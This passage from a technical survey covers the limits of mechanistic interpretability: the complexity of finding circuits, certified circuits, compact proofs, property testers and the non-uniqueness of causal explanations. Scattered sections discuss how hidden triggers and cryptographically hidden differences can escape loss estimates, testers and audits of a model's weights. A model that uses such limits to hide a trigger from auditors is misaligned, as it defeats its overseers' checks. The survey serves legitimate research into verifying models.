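| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons that carry a behaviour over to other inputs when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
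| Find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Polynomial time | Open |

A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit on a given input by running it, but choosing among the possible circuits is hard. If the circuit must work on every possible input, checking it is hard too, because the check includes deciding whether two networks ever differ. Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> is the class of problems that combine a hard search with a hard check of this kind. Someone who could solve any NP problem instantly could check each circuit instantly, but would still have to search for the right one.

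These searches remain intractable even when the network's depth is limited. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, such as a fast method that always finds a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

The fourth task in the table is easy because it requires much less. The researcher lists the neurons and imagines removing them in order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one usually doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point in about ten checks for 1,000 neurons. The remaining circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons it doesn't need.

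A popular automated method goes through the network one part at a time and removes each part that hardly affects the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method runs too fast to solve the hard problems, so it probably finds circuits of this weaker kind. They think this helps explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. The argument is convincing for the unnecessary parts, but the failures on new inputs are more simply explained by researchers testing the circuits on only a few inputs.

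### Circuits with a certificate

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address untested inputs with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. They connect the full network and a proposed circuit to the same input, then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of some given ones. Starting from the full network, they remove a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within that tolerance.

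In small vision networks, they compared this with removing parts based on sampled images. The percentages measure how often the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance over the whole range.

| Images | Circuits found by sampling: average size, time, share that held | Certified circuits: average size, time |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 parts, 0.23 seconds, 46.5% | 19.2 parts, 50 minutes |
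| Handwritten digits | 12.6 parts, 0.31 seconds, 19.2% | 15.8 parts, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 parts, 0.11 seconds, 27.6% | 29.6 parts, 17 minutes |
| Runway views from an aircraft | 5.8 parts, 0.01 seconds, 9.5% | 6.8 parts, 3 minutes |

The certified circuits held every time, which was guaranteed because the method never accepts a circuit that the verifier rejects. The failures of the ordinary circuits are more informative. Most of them failed on images very close to the ones used to find them, and adding a few more parts fixed this. The certificates don't cover images further away, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

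"Minimal" can mean several things for such a circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a six-part network that has two on/off inputs, *a* and *b*. Part 1 copies *b*, parts 2 and 3 copy *a*, parts 4 and 5 are on when exactly one of *a* and *b* is on, and part 6 is always off. The output is on when an odd number of parts are on, so it always equals *b*.

| Guarantee | Example | What it can miss |
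|---|---|---|
| Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | all six parts | part 6 does nothing |
| Removing any single part breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 can go together |
| Removing any group of parts breaks it | 2 and 4 | part 1 is enough by itself |
| No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 | |

Stronger guarantees take more checks. For a network with *N* parts, the first guarantee takes about log *N* checks and the second takes up to about *N*<sup>2</sup>. If adding parts can never break a working circuit, the third takes only *N* checks, because a part the circuit needs now will still be needed after other parts are removed. Hadad and colleagues show that a suitable choice of certificate ensures this property, which the six-part example lacks. Even with this property, finding the smallest circuit remains hard.

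### Proofs that use an explanation

A good explanation should make a network's behaviour easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each a program that reads the weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

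The explanation of the models is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Several proofs used different amounts of this explanation.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
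| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining limits | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because of how attention averages over its input. If the model gives the right answer on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

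Shorter proofs rely on worst-case assumptions about everything the explanation leaves out, and the effects of these assumptions build up. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, this problem would probably get worse with each added layer.

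Two follow-ups applied the method to networks with ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They found that its 512 neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing a rectangle. When they tried every input, the approximation was off by only 3–5%, but the quick proof guaranteed only that the error was at most 48–70%. A good explanation can therefore get a weak guarantee because the proof is poor.

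In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from two earlier explanations of such networks, so the method can at least help compare explanations.

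### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has since pursued a weaker goal than proof. In 2025 it set out to estimate facts about a network's outputs from its weights more accurately than random sampling can with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces a conjecture behind this programme, the matching sampling principle. The principle, as stated in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about related work, is that some method that uses a network's structure should do at least as well as sampling on anything sampling can estimate.

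*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling, without running the network. But training creates structure that random weights lack, and ARC expects trained networks to be much more difficult.

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats such an estimate of a trained model's loss as an explanation of the model. ARC studied three recurrent networks from a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. It fully understands the smallest of the three but not the largest, so having every weight is not enough for a full explanation, even at this size.

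Like a random sample, even an excellent estimate of the loss could miss a hidden trigger.

### Reading only some of the weights

A large network may have too many weights to read. Czumaj and Sohler count reading one weight as one query, and ask how many queries a tester needs to recognise a network that never fires. The network has *n* on/off inputs, one hidden layer of *m* ReLU neurons and one output.

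An exact answer requires reading nearly every weight, because a single unread weight could make the network fire. The tester therefore only has to distinguish networks that never fire from networks that are far from never firing. A network is far if changing a fraction *ε* of the weights in each layer can't reduce the share of inputs on which it fires to *δ* or less.

Their tester picks some inputs and some hidden neurons at random and reads only the weights that connect them to each other and to the output. It then checks whether this smaller network ever produces an output clearly above zero. The number of weights it reads depends on *ε* and on the acceptable chance of a mistake, but not on the size of the network.

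Testing random inputs can work far worse than reading the weights. Czumaj and Sohler describe a network that fires only when the active inputs in one group outnumber those in a second group by more than two to one, although the second group is twice as large. With about 100,000 inputs and a suitable *ε*, a random input makes this network fire with probability below 10<sup>−180</sup>. Someone who tests random inputs would almost certainly never see it fire, but the weight-reading tester would probably reject it.

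These results describe how the number of readings grows, and the tester isn't practical in this form. With *ε* at 0.1 and a one-in-three chance of a mistake, the proof's sample sizes come to about 10<sup>22</sup> weights, far more than any existing network has. A more careful proof might reduce this number considerably.

The definition of "far" also lets the tester accept a network with a hidden trigger, because a network that fires on a single input counts as close to one that never fires. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every large enough network of this kind is close either to one that never fires or to one that fires whenever any input is on. With 1,000 inputs and *δ* at 1%, changing less than a fifth of the weights in each layer is enough to turn any such network into a close match for one of these two.

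Two lower bounds show how much the result depends on its conditions:

- If the tester must never reject a network that really is silent, it has to read a number of weights at least proportional to *m*. With fewer readings, there is always some way to fill in the unread weights so that the network never fires, so the tester has to accept.
- If the inputs that matter come from an unknown source instead of being equally likely, the number of queries grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>1−1/*k*</sup>, for every constant *k* above 1. That is almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

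The proof of the second bound uses a network with a pattern hidden in its weights. In the simplest version, the inputs form secret pairs, and the two members of a pair have matching connections to some of the hidden neurons. The network is silent on most inputs but fires when only one pair is on, and the unknown source supplies exactly those inputs. A tester can't tell this network from a silent one until it examines both members of a pair, which takes on the order of √*n* queries, or more if the inputs form larger groups.

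### Whether code always tells more than queries

Cryptographers have asked whether a program's code can be scrambled so that someone who has it can learn no more in a reasonable amount of time than they could by querying the program.

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (2001) that no scrambling method can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two programs. Program A returns a secret number if given a secret password, and zero otherwise. Program B takes another program as input, runs it on the password and reports whether the result is the secret number.

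Someone with any working code for A, however scrambled, can give it to B and get the answer "yes", but someone who can only query A has no code to give it. If the password has 100 bits, they will almost certainly see only zeros, so they can't tell A from a program that always returns zero. Barak and colleagues also combined A and B into a single program whose code quickly reveals something that no feasible number of queries would.

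The same paper defined a weaker kind of scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, which suggests the opposite conclusion. Given two programs of the same size that compute the same function, it scrambles either one so that no efficient method can determine which was the original. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied cryptographic assumptions, though such methods are still far too slow for everyday use.

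Suppose one program combines features 2 and 5 before adding feature 7, another of the same size combines features 5 and 7 first, and someone scrambles both. A reader given one of the scrambled programs could see all its code and learn its function by running it on all 1,024 inputs, but couldn't feasibly work out which order the original program used.

Researchers have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that two models can differ in ways that no efficient tester can detect. All of these results concern programs that someone designed to hide something. Ordinary training doesn't aim to hide anything, so a network's weights are better evidence for the people who trained it than for someone who received it from a party they don't trust.

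## One behaviour, many mechanisms

The argument that weights make queries unnecessary may not apply to explanations of a component's internal steps, because it requires any two explanations in the class to differ on at least one prediction. These explanations refer to gates or variables, which don't appear in a list of weights, so researchers also need a rule for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Under the usual rules, conflicting explanations can pass every test, even when the researcher can read and set every value in the network.

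### Testing a proposed mechanism

Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then work out what each part computes. Others start from an algorithm and search the network for places that could hold the algorithm's variables.

We can try both approaches on the small XOR network from earlier. In that network, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> copy the inputs, *h*<sub>3</sub> is 1 when both inputs are 1, and the output neuron fires when *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 2*h*<sub>3</sub> is more than ½.

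Researchers judge a circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different output from the whole network. A circuit that leaves out *h*<sub>3</sub> fires whenever at least one input is 1. Its output is wrong only when both inputs are 1, so its circuit error is ¼.

Researchers use interchange interventions to judge an algorithm. They take the part of the network that supposedly holds a variable and copy its value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). They then do the same to the variable in the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

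Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of source–base pairs on which the two outputs match. Suppose the algorithm first computes a variable, "both", which is true when both inputs are 1. It then outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and "both" is false. If a researcher matches "both" to *h*<sub>3</sub>, the outputs match on all 16 pairs and the IIA is 1. If the researcher picks *h*<sub>1</sub> instead, they match on only seven and the IIA is 0.44.

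A network may also spread a variable over several neurons. To allow for this, an alignment map reversibly converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher swaps one of the new numbers between runs and then converts the list back into activations. For example, a map could turn (*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub>) into (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub>). The first new number is 1 when only the first input is 1, and the second is 1 when only the second input is 1. Swapping either of them always gives the output that the algorithm "only the first, or only the second" predicts, so this algorithm also has an IIA of 1.

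An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some alignment map, every permitted intervention on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Researchers usually permit only interventions that set variables to values some input produces. By this standard, the small network carries out both algorithms, although one ends in an AND gate and the other in an OR gate.

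### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Méloux and colleagues systematically looked for such conflicts in networks small enough that they could list every circuit. They trained their main example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 with a circuit error of zero.

They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In each reading, every neuron has a cutoff, activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0, and each neuron's value must follow from the values of the neurons that feed it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from algorithms. They tested only two and found 159 ways to place the algorithms' variables in the network with an IIA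 of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations are incompatible by the paper's definition, but examples from a second XOR network of the same size suggest that many of the conflicts are mild. One circuit in that network has 24 readings. One of its hidden neurons takes three activation levels, so the cut can go in two places, and each makes the neuron a different gate. Other readings use the same cuts and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces. A researcher could tell such readings apart by setting those values by hand.

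Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect alignments in this second network, with 12 placements in total. Two of the four are the other two with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps. Removing these leaves two algorithms and six placements. One algorithm computes "at least one" and "not both" and joins them with AND. The other does the same, then needlessly joins the result with "at least one" again. The placements differ partly because two neurons both carry "at least one". The remaining explanations do disagree about the mechanism, but much less than one would expect from the original totals.

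The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. The reading counts are underestimates because the researchers checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. They also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

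Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues fixed the width at three and trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. They had expected that training on more gates would make a network use its neurons more efficiently, which would allow fewer explanations. Language models have far more neurons than these networks and also perform far more tasks, so the two trends don't predict how many explanations a language model would have.

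The largest network in the study told handwritten zeros from ones and had layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. The researchers could not list all its circuits, so they searched the last four layers separately and found 3,209 circuits that perfectly reproduced those layers' output. Each circuit still works when attached to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits. This is limited evidence about larger networks, because these circuits differ only in the last few neurons.

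Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Size can't distinguish between different readings of one circuit, because they all involve the same neurons. The circuit with 24 readings was among the 12 sparsest of the 59 perfect circuits in its network. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. As with other orders of preference, a researcher would need some reason to think that trained networks favour small circuits, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for using few neurons.

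### When any alignment map is allowed

The alignment map in the small XOR example only subtracted one activation from another. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test worthless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
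2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would make the network give each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron and still have one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

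Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network. The paper argues that the assumptions are reasonable and proves that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision satisfy the second one with probability 1.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. For a layer that holds one variable, it works as follows.

1. Convert each activation pattern that an input can produce into a list of new numbers, chosen so that every number in the list identifies the pattern by itself. There are enough real numbers to do this because the patterns can be put in a numbered list. Each new number therefore also identifies the input, and with it the value of the variable.
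2. Swap the number assigned to the variable between two runs. The list now identifies the source by that number and the base by the others. No input produces such a mixed list, so the proof can choose freely which activations it converts back into.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output for that source and base. Some activations make the network give this output, by the third assumption, so let the mixed list convert back into a set of those that no other list uses.

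A map of this kind is a lookup table. For a component with ten on/off features and an algorithm with one variable, the table has 1,047,552 entries for mixed lists, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. The table stores the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be capable of producing them. If a network that meets the assumptions combines features 2 and 5 before adding feature 7, some map will make the network appear to combine 5 and 7 first.

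More queries would not solve this problem. An explanation here consists of an algorithm and an alignment map, and the class allows every map. For each algorithm that solves the task, some map fits the results of every possible interchange intervention. Even the full set of results would not rule out any of these algorithms, so no teaching set exists.

A smaller class can make the same queries informative again. If the researcher has to choose the map before testing, a single mismatch rules out that combination of map and algorithm.

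Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. When the map was a small, flexible neural network, the IIA reached 100% on models with random weights.

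A model with random weights can't do this task, so the theorem doesn't cover the result. The map itself must have learned to do the task. It also worked on new sentences that used the names it had trained on, but the IIA was low when they used other names.

Flexible maps can also fail during training. On a different task, about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50% with any map. The researchers attributed this to a map that was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

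### Linear maps and parasite features

One response is to allow only linear maps, whose outputs are weighted sums of the activations. This excludes lookup tables. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA from the beginning of training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

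The restriction to linear maps is justified only if the network stores the relevant information linearly. There is evidence that some information isn't stored linearly, such as the days of the week, which language models place around a circle. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma, because linear maps can miss real mechanisms and unrestricted maps can find false ones.

Linear maps can find false mechanisms too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that separates the inputs into two groups and another that changes the output.

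In their thought experiment, a model chooses between "is" and "are" using an internal number *n*, which is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Someone adds a neuron *g*, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. Its output connects to nothing, so it can't affect what the model writes.

Suppose *g* is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", *n* is −1 for both, and a linear map turns (*g*, *n*) into (*g*, *n* − *g*). The map gives (−1, 0) for "the man". Swapping in the +1 from "the woman" and converting back gives *n* = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model now writes "are". The map gives (1, −2) for "the woman", and swapping in the −1 from "the man" gives *n* = −2 − 1 = −3, so the model writes "is". These interventions make gender appear to control the verb form, but only the map connects the two.

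*Parasite Features* proves that some reversible linear map can join two such directions whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations, the type of map researchers normally use. *Parasite Features* also reports training a map in the language model Pythia-1b that makes a subject's gender control the number of the verb.

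The gender rule is easy to reject because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. The paper's other main example is more troubling because it passes this check. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for whether to carry a one, but rotations had failed to find this variable. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map and found directions that seemed to hold it. Copying "no carry" into a sum that needed a carry lowered the answer by ten, as the algorithm predicts.

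But deleting those directions only lowered the model's accuracy at arithmetic from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random directions left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, since another part of the model might have taken over. A further experiment gives stronger evidence, because the same method could make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do. The map seems to have linked one direction, which happens to separate the two kinds of sum, to another that shifts the answer.

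### Whether rival circuits do the same thing

Two studies from 2026 looked for rival circuits in language models, and they disagree about whether the circuits are interchangeable.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and should predict "D". They filled each sequence with words from one of four frequency bands or, for comparison, from a mixed set. They then ran an automated pruning search on five Pythia models, using three fresh samples for each of the five word sets, and got 75 circuits.

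The circuits' connections differed widely. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared on average 39% of the connections found in either, and two from different bands shared 37%. Repeating the search with new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

The differences seemed to have little to do with word frequency. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly detected different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many circuits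 that carry out the same computation.

The individual circuits seem to be incomplete parts of one mechanism, built around the same core. They aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, but those found with more common words had an accuracy of only 71.7% on rarer ones. They also aren't independent backups for each other, since removing any one of them reduced accuracy to almost zero.

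Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the input, studying how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Mahale listed the choices a competent analyst could defend, such as how to remove a connection, how to score a circuit and how small to make it, and took every option from published software. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as "a sparse mechanism in the late layers".

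Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of these circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the mechanism was widely distributed in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it was sparse and in the late layers. The scoring method was the most influential choice, but standardising it only reduced disagreement to 59.4%.

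Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. That is still high for disagreement about where in the model a behaviour happens, though the rate for random circuits of equal size was higher, at 38.2%.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they answered the same examples correctly. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, hardly more than chance given how often each was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence against Makou and colleagues' view that different circuits carry out the same computation.

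The two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests. A third of Mahale's circuits contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples, so they can't do the task and aren't rival explanations of how the model does it. The larger circuits were right up to 95% of the time but made mistakes on different examples. Makou and colleagues mostly compared average accuracy, which would not reveal such a difference. Two circuits can therefore be equally accurate on average but compute different functions, which makes them different explanations if the standard is agreement on every input. The studies also used different models, tasks and search methods, and Mahale's covers only one model and one task.

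A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Some keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. So a circuit with zero measured error may rely on connections that the explanation leaves out.

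### Different neurons, same answer

Yavuz exhaustively tested rival groups of neurons using questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three language models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate name on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

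Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subsets that changed the answer had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models. Among the questions where all twelve neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on three of ten questions in one model, seven of ten in another and seven of eight in the third.

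Such alternatives can be parts of one mechanism. Suppose each of the 12 neurons pushes the model towards "Simba" by one unit, and their effects add up. If the model prefers "Scar" by 3.5 units, any four neurons can change the answer, and the 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If it prefers "Scar" by 6.5 units, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The same sum can therefore produce several separate groups or no two that are separate, depending on how strongly the model prefers "Scar".

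Yavuz's measurements are broadly consistent with this. Adding up single-neuron effects, with some scaling, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, compared with 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

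### Whether researchers need a single explanation

Researchers could rule out more explanations by adding tests, since each of the false mechanisms above would fail some reasonable one. The flexible maps for random models stopped working on new names, and deleting the supposed carry variable left the model able to add. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts of the network it leaves out make no difference to the behaviour. None of these tests guarantees a unique explanation. If two neurons both carry "at least one", the network holds that value in two places, and a correct account would mention both.

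That is a reason to report what the surviving explanations have in common. Joshi and colleagues favour stating the whole set of explanations that the evidence can't separate. For the Lion King question, a researcher would say that 12 neurons push towards "Simba" and their effects roughly add up, without naming four of them as the mechanism. For the copying task, the researcher would describe the core that most circuits share. Mahale proposes something similar for official filings, in which companies would list the defensible ways to do the analysis and report what share of them support the claim. Even a lenient requirement of 80% support would have ruled out every statement in Mahale's study.

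The remaining explanations may have nothing useful in common. If the class allows every alignment map, they include every algorithm that solves the task, and the only claim they share is that the network solves it. Researchers therefore still have to restrict the class, and should say how they did so.

Others question whether it matters that several explanations survive. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Two explanations of a network might likewise be equally good for predicting and controlling it. This argument came up in a dispute about an earlier type of false mechanism. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's activations along a direction could affect the output through a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan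 Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still let researchers predict and control the model.

The reply is convincing as long as the rival explanations agree about every intended use of the network. They may agree about one use but not another. *Parasite Features* found directions in Llama that let a researcher raise or lower the answer to a sum by ten. But someone who deleted those directions to stop the model from carrying would find that it could still add.
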